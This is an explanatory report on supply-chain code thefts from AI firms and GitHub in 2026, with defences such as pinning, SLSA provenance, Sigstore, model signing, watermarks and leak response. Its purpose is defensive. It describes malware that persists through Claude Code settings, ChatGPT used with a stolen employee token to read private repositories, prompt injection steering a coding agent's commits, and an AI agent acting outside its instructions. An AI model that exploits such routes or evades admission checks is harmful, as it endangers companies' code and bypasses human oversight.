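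The researchers found tokens on the forum's server that showed who had signed in. Some belonged to OpenAI employees, and the tokens also worked on ChatGPT. The researchers could use one employee's account to ask ChatGPT to open files in a GitHub repository named "Monorepo". People familiar with OpenAI's systems told the *Journal* that Monorepo holds the company's algorithmic secrets, the techniques that make its models faster and more efficient. They didn't think it held model weights.

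The accounts differ on how much the researchers read. According to Mint, they could read files and stopped when they realised the material was sensitive. NDTV's *OpenAI Hack In Under 72 Hours* says they neither downloaded nor examined the source code. OpenAI's review found "limited reads" of information about private repositories and of code changes. To prove they had access, the researchers suggested a small edit to a documentation file, which nobody accepted.

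NDTV reports that the operation took less than 72 hours and less than $3,000 in AI model fees. OpenAI paid a bounty of $6,500. On RAND's scale, that budget matches OC2, a single capable hacker. The comparison somewhat overstates what amateurs could do, because three specialists carried out the operation using a version of Claude that Anthropic reserves for qualified security workers. But the security company ThreatDown told the *Journal* that criminals sell access to such accounts for as little as $800.

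As in the CamoLeak attack, permission checks would not have helped, because the account had every right to read Monorepo.

### A control for each step

Each step of the pattern has at least one ordinary countermeasure, though none is free.

| Step | Control | Theft it could have stopped | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers publish a poisoned version through a trusted project | Isolated build runners | TanStack | Slower builds |
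| A developer's machine installs it | Pinned versions and a waiting period | OpenAI in May; probably Nx | Later security fixes |
| An editor installs a poisoned extension | Approved extensions, no automatic updates | GitHub | Reviews and older tools |
| The malware collects credentials | A separate environment for outside code | Any of the thefts from developers' machines | Setup and awkward debugging |
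| The credentials open private code | Short-lived, narrow tokens | None entirely, but smaller losses | More logins and broken scripts |

A build runner is the machine that runs one job in a build pipeline. An isolated runner starts clean for each job, and the company destroys it afterwards. A job that tests an outsider's code has no permission to publish and shares no cache with the jobs that produce releases. This separation would have blocked the route into TanStack, but only TanStack, not OpenAI, could have set it up. An AI company can isolate only its own pipelines, which protects its secrets and its customers. Isolation makes builds slower because each clean machine has to fetch or rebuild files that a shared cache would have supplied.

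Pinning means recording the exact version of every dependency, usually with a digital fingerprint of its contents, so that every install of the project gives the same code. Suppose a poisoned version stays available for three hours, and each of a company's 500 developers fetches the newest version once a week at a random time. Each developer has a 3-in-168 chance of getting it, or about 1.8%. The chance that at least one of the 500 gets it is over 99.9%. If everyone uses a pinned list that one engineer updates once a week, that chance falls to about 1.8%.

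But if the engineer pins a poisoned version, all 500 machines get it. Pinning can also preserve that version after the registry has removed it, which is why Mistral told its customers to search their version lists, build caches and stored system images. Pinning works best with a waiting period, so that only versions that have been public for some days can be added to the list.

OpenAI had already begun deploying this control, a setting that refuses very new packages, after an earlier incident involving the JavaScript library Axios. OpenAI says the setting would have prevented the download, but the two employees' devices hadn't yet received it. A company should probably give such a setting first to the people who can open the most sensitive code.

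For editor extensions, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Security incident impacting GitHub internal repositories* (2026) recommends keeping a list of approved developer tools and, in high-security environments, turning off automatic updates. With updates off, the GitHub employee would have received the bad version only by installing it by hand during those 39 minutes. However, somebody has to review the queue of requests, and developers who dislike waiting may move their work to an unmanaged laptop, which is worse.

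The approved list, pinned versions and waiting period should apply to AI coding agents as well as people, because an agent may install a package mid-task without anyone choosing it. Clubic reports that the May malware also hid in settings files that make Claude Code and VS Code run commands automatically. Removing the poisoned package left those commands in place, so the malware restarted when the developer next opened the tool.

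Installing and running dependencies in a separate environment, such as a temporary virtual machine, is a more thorough protection if the developer keeps passwords and tokens elsewhere. Malware would still run there but would have no credentials to steal, and deleting the machine would delete the malware. Developers tend to weaken this arrangement by copying their credentials in when a task fails without them.

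The environment also needs a copy of the project's source code to run with the dependencies, and malware can read that copy. For training code, the company should therefore also let the environment send data only to a short list of addresses. This breaks some tools, and someone has to diagnose each failure.

Short-lived tokens limit how long a thief can use them. The Nx contributor's machine fetched the poisoned package seven days before the attackers released the altered extension. If every credential on that machine had expired within a day, the attackers might have had none left to use, unless the malware was still there to collect new ones. Expiry helped less at TanStack, where the attackers took a token from a running build and used it immediately. Even a token that expires in an hour can give an attacker with a fast connection enough time to clone many repositories.

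Narrow tokens are probably more valuable for protecting code. The May attacks on OpenAI and GitHub both began with malware on one or two employees' devices. OpenAI reported access to a limited subset of repositories, while GitHub lost thousands. Part of the difference may come from how quickly each company reacted or what the attackers wanted. Even so, an attacker can't take 3,800 repositories with a token that opens only the four its owner is working on.

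A company that keeps most of its code in one repository will find it hard to limit an access token to a small part of that code. Code-hosting services usually grant permission to read a whole repository, so anyone who can read a menu function can also read the training code stored with it. Engineers like large shared repositories because one change can update every part that depends on it. To restrict access to its most sensitive code, a company has to move that code into separate repositories and give up some of this convenience.

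In the July break-in, access was too broad in a different way. A token from a discussion forum also opened ChatGPT and a path to source code, which it never should have done. OpenAI narrowed what those tokens could do and revoked the affected ones. Narrowing tokens this way is among the easiest fixes available, since few employees need a forum login to reach a repository.

### How long to wait for an update

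The poisoned releases for which Mistral and Nx gave times were each available for less than four hours, so waiting even one day before installing updates would have avoided them. A longer wait protects against attacks that take longer to discover, but with diminishing returns. In 2024, a Microsoft engineer found a hidden backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool that most Linux systems include, about five weeks after the first poisoned release, and few companies would want to delay every update that long.

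Waiting also relies on somebody else finding the problem first. If every company waited seven days, fewer people would run new versions during those days, and some malware would go unnoticed for longer. Waiting would still help, because security companies scan new packages automatically and don't need victims to find malware, but it works less well against malware that scanners can't recognise.

The greater drawback is that security fixes also arrive late. When developers publish a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, and AI models make this quicker. OpenAI's forum was open to attack because a fix had gone unapplied for about a year. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI president Greg Brockman expects AI to make both old flaws and forgotten permissions easier to find. He asked ChatGPT to check his own simple website, and in about 15 minutes it found 13 problems,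 including an insecure version of a common JavaScript library. His company sells such tools, but anyone can repeat the test on their own site.

So the waiting period should depend on the type of update. A company can make ordinary updates wait a week and let a named engineer approve an urgent security fix the same day. The engineer should look for an independent notice of the flaw, because an attacker can easily describe a poisoned release as a security fix. It also helps to read the changes, or have a model read them, and to try the new version first on a machine without credentials.

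Exceptions take staff time, and a company with thousands of dependencies will have many exceptions. OpenAI seems to have decided that the work was worth considerable disruption. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in remarks quoted by Mint that after the summer's incidents the company put 25% of its production engineers on defence and suspended their other projects. Smaller companies can reduce the work by using fewer dependencies, which also exposes them to fewer people's mistakes.

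### What these thefts mean for reconstruction

Nobody appears to have built a working AI system from the code stolen in May. TeamPCP wanted money, and its behaviour fits extortion and resale better than an attempt to train a model. A buyer might have other plans, and could get the code for $25,000 without the skill needed to steal it.

The sellers asked roughly $56 for each Mistral repository and $25 for each of GitHub's. These low prices are only weak evidence that the files contained nothing extraordinary, because thieves may not recognize valuable code and respectable laboratories can't openly bid for it.

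If Mistral is right that the attackers missed its core repositories, the theft does little to help anyone reproduce its best models. But Mistral hasn't published a definition of "core". A repository of old fine-tuning experiments could fall outside that definition and still save a rival some work, especially if it records what failed. Both Mistral's statement and the attackers' description of training code could therefore be true.

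Judging by their names, the stolen files may be internal versions of programs that Mistral already publishes for running and fine-tuning its models, many of which have public weights. If so, a buyer would gain only the differences between the internal and public versions. Those differences could matter for particular uses, such as a finance or legal assistant.

In an AND-OR tree, these thefts would count as common-cause failures. By the attackers' count, Mistral lost about 450 repositories in one campaign, and GitHub lost thousands through one employee's device. A thief who takes that many repositories needn't know in advance which files matter, because a model can sort them later.

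OpenAI's July incident is more worrying for reconstruction than the May thefts, although the researchers took nothing of value. Monorepo reportedly holds the kind of methods that a rival with its own chips could use immediately. Copying all of it through a chatbot would have been slow and might have attracted attention. But someone who wanted a ten-line training trick would need to open only one file, and an investigator might later describe that theft as "limited reads" also.

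## Verifying where code came from

Besides waiting before it installs an update, a company can check where the update came from. Provenance lets it check who wrote and who approved each change to a program, which source code produced the program, and whether anyone has altered the program since.

### One release from commit to deployment

Suppose an engineer changes one line of the program that filters a company's training data so that the program keeps longer documents, then saves the change as a commit.

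Git, the most common system for tracking versions of code, identifies each commit, or saved version, by a digest, which is a short string of fixed length that a hash function computes from any amount of data. Under the hash function SHA-256, for example, the digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 digest, so a matching digest shows that a file is unchanged. Each Git commit's digest also covers the digest of the commit before it, so rewriting an old commit changes the digest of every later one.

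A digest doesn't show who made the change, and Git accepts any name that a programmer types into the author field. The engineer therefore adds a digital signature. She keeps a private key secret, and anyone may have the matching public key. Her computer produces the signature from the private key and the commit's digest, and anyone with the public key can check it. The signature proves that somebody with her private key signed exactly this commit, but that person could be a thief who has taken over her laptop.

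A colleague reads an engineer's change and approves it. The code-hosting service records the approval for that exact version, so if the engineer edits another line, she needs a new approval.

An isolated build runner fetches the approved commit and its pinned dependencies, and packages the program. The build service, which controls the runner, calculates the package's digest and writes an attestation that lists the commit and the build instructions. It signs the attestation with a key that the build steps can't access, and records the signature in an append-only log.

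When someone tries to start the program on the company's cluster, software called an admission controller decides whether the program may run. The controller recalculates the package's digest and compares it with the one in the attestation. It then checks the signature, the log entry, and whether the package came from the expected repository and build service. If anyone altered the package after the build, the digests differ and the cluster rejects it. GitHub's *Artifact Attestations is generally available* (2024) describes such a controller for Kubernetes, a common system for managing clusters.

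Companies can easily skip this last check, but GitHub's *Artifact attestations* warns that generating attestations brings no security benefit unless somebody verifies them. Verification can also be incomplete. The blog Engineer in Tokyo explained that GitHub's command-line tool matched the expected owner or repository against the signer's certificate and didn't need the rest of the attestation. A company that wants to verify the other details has to add its own checks.

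### What an attestation contains

The attestation for the engineer's package could combine two open specifications. The first, in-toto, defines a common frame for signed statements about the steps in making software. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, or SLSA (pronounced "salsa"), defines what goes inside the frame when the step is a build. A small example might look like this:

```
{
  "_type": "in-toto statement, version 1",
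  "subject": [{
    "name": "data-filter-2.4",
    "digest": {"sha256": "9f2c..."}
  }],
  "predicateType": "SLSA provenance, version 1",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "standard package build",
      "externalParameters": {
        "repository": "data-filter",
        "ref": "main"
      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [{
        "uri": "data-filter",
        "digest": {"gitCommit": "7fd1..."}
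      }]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": {"id": "isolated-builder"},
      "metadata": {
        "invocationId": "8841",
        "startedOn": "2026-10-05T09:14:00Z"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The values are invented. A real attestation would have full digests, and web addresses in place of several of the short names.

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `_type` | The version of the in-toto frame |
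| `subject` | The package's name and digest, which tie the statement to one exact file |
| `predicateType` | The kind of statement, here a record of a build |
| `predicate` | The statement itself |
| `buildDefinition` | The inputs to the build |
| `buildType` | The template for the build, which fixes how to interpret the inputs |
| `externalParameters` | Inputs chosen by users of the build service, here a repository and branch; the verifier must check these |
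| `resolvedDependencies` | What the build fetched, including the exact source commit |
| `runDetails` | Facts about this particular run |
| `builder` | The build service, which the verifier has to trust |
| `metadata` | The run's number and starting time, useful for finding its logs |

SLSA requires verifiers to accept only specific pairs of signer and builder. Otherwise, anyone with a signing key could name a trusted build service in the `builder` field.

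SLSA requires only a best effort to list dependencies, even at its highest build level, so the build may have used a library that isn't on the list. This attestation also doesn't record who wrote or approved the commit, which SLSA covers in separate attestations from the code-hosting service.

### SLSA's levels

SLSA 1.2, the current version, defines one set of levels for builds in *Build* and another for source code in *Source*.

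| Level | What it requires | What a verifier learns |
|---|---|---|
| Build L1 | A record of how the build service made the package | Whether the release process made an honest mistake; the record is trivial to forge |
| Build L2 | A hosted build service that signs the record itself | Whether anyone altered the package after the build |
| Build L3 | Isolated builds, with signing secrets out of their reach | The same, plus strong evidence against tampering during the build |
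| Source L1 | A version-control system | Which exact version of the source somebody used |
| Source L2 | A permanent history and signed records of each change | Who made each change, and when |
| Source L3 | Continuous enforcement of the organisation's own rules | Which rules applied to each change |
| Source L4 | Agreement by two trusted people on every change | That no single person could change the code alone |

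SLSA lists past attacks that its different levels address. At the cryptocurrency exchange SushiSwap, a contractor with repository access added code that redirected money to themselves. A second reviewer might have caught this change. At the software company SolarWinds, attackers altered the build system so that it inserted malicious code into each release. Reviewing the source code would not have revealed this, because the source was clean.

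A package's level doesn't take into account the levels of its dependencies, so a program at Build L3 can still contain a malicious library. SLSA's maintainers are drafting another set of levels for how organisations take in outside packages, according to SLSA's *Current activities*. At the strictest draft level, developers couldn't bypass the system that takes in packages, and a hostile package couldn't tamper with the record of its arrival. The draft leaves waiting periods and malware scans to each organisation.

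### Signing without permanent keys

With traditional signing, a thief who copies an engineer's private key can sign as her for years, and she has to persuade everyone who trusts her old public key to stop trusting it.

Sigstore, a free open-source project, replaces permanent signing keys with temporary ones. According to Sigstore's *Overview*, the signing tool creates a new key pair and presents a login token proving that it acts for a certain person or build job. Fulcio, a certificate authority, checks the token and issues a short-lived certificate that links the public key to that identity. The tool signs the file, discards the private key, and records the file's digest, the signature and the certificate in Rekor, Sigstore's public log. A verifier can later use this record to confirm that the certificate was valid when the tool signed the file.

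A successful check proves that somebody in control of a particular account or build job signed this exact file during a short period. An attacker who steals the login token can get a genuine certificate too. The account's owner can discover this from the log, but only if they check it for signatures they didn't make. Sigstore's *Security model* acknowledges that misbehaviour by Sigstore's own services might also go undetected if no outsiders monitor the logs.

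### Reproducible builds

A verifier who checks signatures must still trust the build service. Reproducible builds reduce the need for that trust. A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source, tools and instructions gets a bit-for-bit identical file. A second organisation can then rebuild the data filter on its own machines and compare digests. To escape notice, an attacker would have to compromise both build systems in the same way.

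Making a build reproducible takes work because details such as the time of the build and the order in which a tool reads files vary between runs. When two builds are identical, this shows only that the package matches the source, so if the source contains a backdoor, both builds will contain it too.

Model weights are much harder to reproduce exactly. Chips working in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding slightly, and the differences can grow over a long training run. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) lists this non-determinism, along with what it calls multi-parent lineage, among the reasons ordinary supply-chain defences are insufficient for AI.

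### Valid provenance on malicious packages

The malicious TanStack packages carried valid provenance. According to SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), their attestations named the correct repository, release workflow and build service. These details were accurate because the attackers' code ran inside the project's own release job and signed with that job's identity. A verifier who checked all three would have accepted the packages.

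Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, called the worm the first documented npm malware with valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance. SLSA's maintainers replied that npm's provenance meets only Build Level 2, which doesn't require builds to be isolated from each other. The attackers used one build to plant files in a cache that another build used, which Build Level 3 forbids. The maintainers have an interest in defending their framework, but its published requirements support their position.

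Build L3 would have blocked this route, but it would not have made the project safe in general. It doesn't cover the unsafe workflow setting that first let the attackers in, and attackers who control the code inside an isolated job can still get an accurate attestation for a malicious package. On GitHub, projects reach Build L3 by running their builds through a shared workflow. They must then trust whoever controls that workflow, and that person becomes a more attractive target for attackers.

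Both jobs that published malicious packages in the attack failed, because a test caught a problem after the packages had gone out. The failures were an obvious sign of the attack, but the usual verification tools don't check whether a job succeeded. SLSA's maintainers estimate that an alert for packages published by failed jobs would have exposed the attack within minutes. Comparing the published packages with ones rebuilt from the clean source on separate machines would also have shown a difference.

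Provenance checks work better against cruder attacks. In the earlier Axios incident, according to an unsigned post by AutoDoc Security Notes, somebody used a stolen token to publish the malicious versions by hand, so those versions lacked the provenance that normal Axios releases have. A company could refuse a package's newest version if it lacks provenance and previous versions had it. Refusing every package without provenance would block a lot of harmless software.

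A valid signature doesn't prove that code is safe, even when there has been no attack. The engineer's longer documents might ruin the next training run, and her signature would still be valid. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) adds that a signed build record doesn't prove that a person had the authority to approve a program.

### Component lists

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a list of a program's components. If somebody finds a flaw in a library, a company can search its SBOMs to find every program that includes that library. SLSA's maintainers compare an SBOM to the ingredients label on food, and SLSA to the safety rules that make the label credible.

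Ordinary software component lists can omit much of what determines an AI system's behaviour, such as its models and datasets. In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the G7 countries, working with the European Commission, published the minimum elements that a list for an AI system should contain. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) says these elements will probably change as AI develops. WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Release Joint Guidance* explains to water utilities that such a list can show which outside services a system uses and which datasets or models may contain sensitive information.

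The guidance is voluntary, though the law firm Morgan Lewis thinks it could help companies meet some duties under the EU AI Act (*US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements*, 2026). The agencies consider a component list "not sufficient" and want companies to connect it to tools that search for known flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*. In July, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners from more than a dozen countries published separate guidance on component lists for software in general, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026).

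A list of components that an engineer writes by hand goes out of date when somebody swaps a dataset. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* describes a tool, kBs-aibom, that examines AI services, agents and training jobs as they run. It marks each detail as declared, inferred or unresolved, so a reader can see which entries are based on someone's claim.

### Signed models

A component list may name the right model while the machine runs an altered copy. Signing the model's files can reveal the difference. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a common method from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group.

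Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that a signing tool calculates a digest for each of a model's files and lists the digests in a manifest. The developer signs this manifest. A user who downloads the model recalculates the digests, and the check fails if even one byte of the weights has changed. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue this way since March 2025.

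Checking the origin matters more for weights than for source code because, as OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) notes, people can't simply inspect weights for malware. But a developer who unknowingly trains on poisoned data will sign the poisoned model, so a signature doesn't prove that a model is safe. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) argues that SLSA and Sigstore largely overlook where training data came from and how a model behaves when it runs. It proposes attestations for training as well, but accepts that finding a subtle backdoor may still require task-specific tests.

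### What provenance does about reconstruction

Reading a file doesn't change its digest or signature, so checking them won't reveal that a thief has read it. A thief can also copy a ten-line training trick into a new program without the signatures, or explain it to someone in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include supply-chain assurance from ISL3 upwards as one of many protections.

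The records are more useful for tracing where a fragment has gone inside the company. To trace the data filter, for example, the security team searches the attestations for builds that used the filter's source commit, then for packages that included the output of those builds, and then checks the deployment records for machines that run those packages. This finds copies that exist only inside finished programs, which a search of repositories would miss. It won't find clones on laptops or lines pasted into a chat.

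A company could also set its admission controller to refuse any job that combines the secret training recipe with the training code unless two compartments have signed their approval. This would make it hard for an employee who has secretly collected both, or an AI agent acting outside its instructions, to run them on the company's chips. In the AND-OR tree, the rule lowers the chance of meeting the requirement for computing power, at least for insiders with no other source. SLSA's maintainers describe using it within one organisation as the easiest case and cite Google's internal system, Binary Authorization for Borg.

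The rule fails if the insider can change the controller. It can also fail if researchers can run notebooks, since the controller may approve the notebook program without checking the code pasted into it. Full checks on every experiment would be slow, and GitHub advises against signing frequent builds that exist only for automated tests. A reasonable compromise is to require complete provenance for large training jobs and less for small ones, because rebuilding a leading model takes a large job.

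An outsider with their own chips can ignore all of this and combine the stolen code with anything they like.

### What the records reveal

Sigstore's certificates contain the signer's email address or details of the build workflow, and its log is public. The digest in a log entry doesn't reveal the code, but the entry could show which employee signed something and when, or that a repository called "cheaper_training_v3" exists. Months of entries could show which projects are active. Entries are permanent, so the company has to choose a private method before it signs anything sensitive.

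| Method | What outsiders can see | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sigstore's public service | The signer's identity, the digest and the time | Permanent disclosure |
| GitHub's private service | Nothing by default | No transparency log; works only with GitHub's build system |
| The company's own log | Nothing, if the log stays private | Staff to run, protect and monitor it |
| Ordinary key pairs | Nothing by default | Keys to guard for years and replace after a theft |

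GitHub automatically uses its private service when a private repository generates attestations. Teleport's *Sigstore attestation* explains that a timestamp service then replaces the public log. axodotdev's *GitHub Artifact Attestations*, written while the feature was in testing, says that private repositories need GitHub's Enterprise plan. The bigger drawback is that the company loses an independent record in which it could find signatures made with a stolen identity.

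A company can get that record back by running its own copy of Rekor, an option described in Sigstore's *Rekor*. The log then becomes a list of the company's sensitive projects, so it needs a high sensitivity label too. Signing with key pairs avoids the log, and OpenSSF's model-signing tool supports it, but it brings back the problems that Sigstore was meant to solve.

Component lists can disclose even more than a log. A full list for an AI product might name the public model it is built on, the datasets and every outside library. A rival could use the list to learn about the design, and an attacker could search it for libraries with known flaws.

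SLSA's verification summaries are a partial solution. A trusted verifier examines the detailed records and signs a short statement that the package passed. Their main purpose is to save each user from repeating the checks, but a company could also use them to keep the details private. Its customers would have to trust the verifier, and they couldn't search the component list themselves when someone announced a new flaw.

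### Code written by AI agents

The signature on a commit identifies an account. If an engineer's coding agent writes code and commits it from her laptop, the commit record may list her as the author of code she has never read. If the agent has its own account, the commit record lists the agent but may not show who gave it the task.

SLSA's rules for source code are based on the assumption that people take responsibility for changes. A "trusted person" must be human, and at Source L4 two trusted people must agree to each change, either the uploader and a reviewer or two reviewers. An agent that uploads code from its own account therefore needs two human reviewers. If it uses an engineer's account, the engineer counts as the uploader and only one other person has to review the change. Applied literally, the rule gives engineers an incentive to hide their agents' work. A company can remove this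 incentive by requiring the same number of people to read the agent's code whichever account it uses.

SLSA also lets organisations skip review for changes made by a "trusted robot", such as Dependabot, which updates dependencies. A robot qualifies only if no single person can influence its identity or code. A coding agent is a poor candidate, even if its own code is well protected, because an attacker could use prompt injection to change what it writes, and so change the company's code without review.

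It is easier to establish which agent did the work than who instructed it. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) describes software that checks an agent's signed description before accepting it. The software verifies the signature, compares the signer with the expected repository and workflow, confirms the log entry and extracts the build provenance. These checks show which source produced the agent, but not who told it to edit the data filter.

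*EVM-Anchored Provenance for AI-Assisted Code Evolution* (2026) argues that in-toto, SLSA and Sigstore's log miss the small steps of AI-assisted programming, and proposes recording those steps on a blockchain. A blockchain makes later changes to the record evident, but the paper acknowledges that someone could still fabricate a step before recording it.

For its most sensitive code, a company should record who set the task, which model and harness the agent used, what instructions and files it received, and who reviewed the result. This record would also support a copyright claim. But the instructions may explain a secret technique in plain English, so the record needs the same label and list of readers as the code.

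## Finding a leak and limiting its damage

A signature on a program stays valid after a thief has copied the program, so a company needs other ways to notice a leak. It may see the copying in its logs, detect the thief touching something it planted, or find the stolen code elsewhere. Sometimes outsiders find the leak first. According to PyPI (2024), the security company JFrog found the leaked access token of one of PyPI's administrators. CrowdSec, a French security company, learned from outsiders that somebody had copied its private code 117 days earlier.

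### Signs of copying

A code-hosting service can record which account cloned a repository, when, from what address and with which token. The most useful alerts compare an account's activity with its own history. If an engineer normally clones two new repositories a month and suddenly clones 170, somebody should phone her that day. A build service may clone 170 repositories every night, so its account needs a different alert, such as one for requests from an unfamiliar machine. If an alert has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going off wrongly for each account each day, 400 accounts would produce about three false alarms a week, which one person can check.

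Some thieves are much harder to spot. Datadog's *Coordinated GitHub API enumeration and access token abuse* (2026) describes campaigns in which attackers used old GitHub accounts and stolen tokens to list companies' repositories and users. Most requests were for public data and looked like ordinary traffic, but some attackers then appear to have cloned private repositories.

Monitoring what leaves a laptop has similar gaps. The malware in the TanStack packages could send stolen credentials through a lookalike web address, a private messaging network or GitHub itself, according to the security company Wiz, cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*. Blocking unfamiliar addresses would not have stopped the malware from using GitHub, because programmers' laptops contact it all day.

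Bulk-copying alerts miss the theft of a ten-line training trick, because opening one file is normal work. For the few files that hold such secrets, the company can log every read and have each file's owner check weekly who opened it. If only six people need the file, the owner can easily spot a seventh name.

### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential, or honeytoken, is a realistic password or key that gives no access and that no legitimate program uses. A company leaves it in a private repository and sets up an alert for any attempt to log in with it. Thieves often search stolen code for credentials and try the ones they find. If each repository has its own decoy, the company also learns which repository leaked.

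GitGuardian's *Grafana and GitHub Breached* recommends decoys for early detection, but the company sells security tools, and there seem to be no good public figures on how often thieves fall for decoys. Decoys are still cheap enough to be worth using. They don't help against a thief who only wants to read the code, and the alert may come months after the code was copied.

### Copies marked for each reader

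Suppose a company gives eight outside reviewers a copy of its data filter. One reviewer's copy contains these lines:

```
doc_len = count_tokens(doc)
if doc_len < 200:
    skip(doc)
```

Another reviewer gets this version:

```
docLen = count_tokens(doc)
if 200 > docLen:
    skip(doc)
```

A company can trace leaked code by giving recipients versions that are written differently but do the same thing. For example, a line that skips documents shorter than 200 tokens can name its variable in four common styles (`doc_len`, `docLen`, `DocLen` and `DOC_LEN`) and write the comparison in either direction (`doc_len < 200` or `200 > doc_len`), which gives 4 × 2 = 8 versions. The company records who received which version. If one appears on a forum, the company can look up whose copy it was.

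*Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (Choi, Gao and Duan, 2026) describes a complete system of this kind for Python. The system uses naming styles and eight pairs of equivalent code patterns to hide a 24-bit mark, which can have about 16.8 million values. In larger files it stores each bit in several places and takes a majority vote when reading the mark. The researchers designed it to identify the AI model that wrote a piece of code, but a company could use the same marks to identify recipients.

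An automatic formatter removes any mark hidden in spaces, blank lines or comments, but it doesn't change variable names or the direction of comparisons, so a mark stored in those survives. In tests by Choi and colleagues, the system recovered 97.6% of marks after someone renamed eight variables, and 94.1% after random changes to a tenth of the marked places.

A thief can remove much more by having an AI model rewrite the program. The model uses its own names and patterns, so it may keep few of the choices that carried the mark. Choi and colleagues regard complete regeneration as a barrier for every mark added to the form of finished code.

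*RoCoMark* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tried to get past this barrier by training its system on code that AI models had rewritten. The researchers then had five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rewrite short marked programs. The detector's average AUROC, the chance that it scores a marked sample above an unmarked one, was 74.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. For code that Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro had rewritten, the detector found the mark in 46% of marked samples and wrongly reported it in 4.6% of unmarked ones.

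In a version of the system not yet trained on rewritten code, the share of marks recovered in full also depended on the rewriting instructions, falling from 57% with the mildest to 31% with the most thorough. *SWaRL* (2026) reports higher AUROC scores for a different system (0.819 and 0.884 on one set of tasks), but the two models used to rewrite the code had only three and seven billion parameters.

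Detection this weak could still be useful for a large program. Suppose 100 stolen functions all carry the same mark and a thief rewrites them with results like those in the MiMo test. The detector would report the mark in about 46 of them, compared with about five in an unrelated program of the same size. For a single ten-line trick, it would miss the mark more than half the time. The marks in these tests also had only four bits, enough to tell 16 recipients apart.

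Marking works best for copies that a company hands out. Engineers who share a repository need identical files, because Git would treat each person's mark as a change to the code. Two recipients can also compare their copies and alter the places that differ. Even an intact mark identifies only the copy, and that copy's recipient may be a victim of theft too, so the company should investigate before accusing anyone.

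### Searching for the code outside

The company can look for unmarked code by searching public code sites and criminal forums for distinctive function names and error messages. It should search only for harmless strings, since pasting secret lines into an outside search service would disclose them. Clone-detection software can compare the structure of two programs while ignoring names and spacing, but it may miss a thorough rewrite, which changes the structure too.

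All these searches require access to the suspect code. A rival that runs a stolen training pipeline on its own cluster has no reason to publish it, so the original owner will see only the resulting model. Searches are therefore better at finding careless leaks and resale than at finding the theft most likely to help someone build a competing system.

### CrowdSec's 117 days

CrowdSec's free software detects attacks on servers, and its users receive a shared blocklist of hostile internet addresses. CrowdSec's private code includes the algorithm for choosing which addresses to list. The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub Repositories* (2026) summarises the company's 18 September report on the theft of this code.

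The thief used a GitHub token from the account of an employee who had just left. CrowdSec had closed the employee's other accounts but kept his GitHub access open so he could finish some work. The company believes the TanStack attack had compromised his laptop. On 22 May, the thief copied about 170 private repositories. CrowdSec removed the account three days later, still unaware of the theft.

On 17 August, someone tried to use a cloud credential from the stolen code. The credential only allowed publishing messages to one topic in an Amazon notification service, and the attempt went no further. The code appeared on a forum on 16 September, and the French site fuitesinfos.fr alerted the company that day.

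| Interval | Length | What could have shortened it or stopped the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned packages appear (11 May) to copying (22 May) | 11 days | Closing GitHub access with his other accounts; tokens that expire within days |
| Copying to removal of the account (25 May) | 3 days | An alert for bulk cloning |
| Removal to the credential test (17 August) | 84 days | Reviewing the account's activity when closing it |
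| Credential test to the outside warning (16 September) | 30 days | An alert on the credential, or a decoy beside it |

The simplest fix would have been to close the employee's GitHub account on his last day, since the thief used it after the employee had left. If he still had work to finish, CrowdSec could have limited his access to the repositories he needed for it. Short token expiry dates might also have prevented the theft, and PyPI recommended "aggressive" ones after its own token leak. But CrowdSec has not said when the malware reached the laptop, so even a one-week token might still have been valid on 22 May.

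The cloning alert is less certain to have worked. When CrowdSec investigated in September, the token no longer existed and did not appear in the GitHub logs the company could check, so GitHub's support staff had to trace it. Logs from May might have shown more, or might never have recorded the token. A company should find out in advance which events its hosting service records and how long it keeps them, and copy the important records to its own storage as they arrive. The company can test the alert by cloning a large batch of repositories from an ordinary account.

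On its own, an alert on the cloud credential could have revealed the leak on 17 August, after 87 days instead of 117.

Grafana Labs, another victim of the TanStack campaign, discovered its loss much sooner. On 16 May, five days after the poisoned packages appeared, it confirmed that criminals had downloaded its codebase (Grafana Labs, 2026). The criminals also demanded a ransom. Thieves who want money have to reveal themselves eventually, but a rival who wants to use the code can stay quiet indefinitely, so a theft could go undetected for longer than the 117 days.

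### What to do first

The steps after a leak come from ordinary software security:

1. Preserve the logs. The company should copy records from the hosting service, cloud providers and affected machines to storage that the intruder can't reach. It should also ask outside services to keep theirs.
2. End the intruder's access. This means closing sessions and cancelling tokens as well as changing passwords.
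3. Replace every exposed secret. The list includes credentials in the stolen code, in its history, and anywhere the infected machine could reach.
4. Work out what the thief copied. Investigators should compare the logs with any published files and look inside old commits and attachments.
5. Tell the people affected. They may include customers, employees, business partners and, where the law requires it, regulators.
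6. Repair the route. The company should fix the fault that let the thief in and check for the same fault elsewhere.

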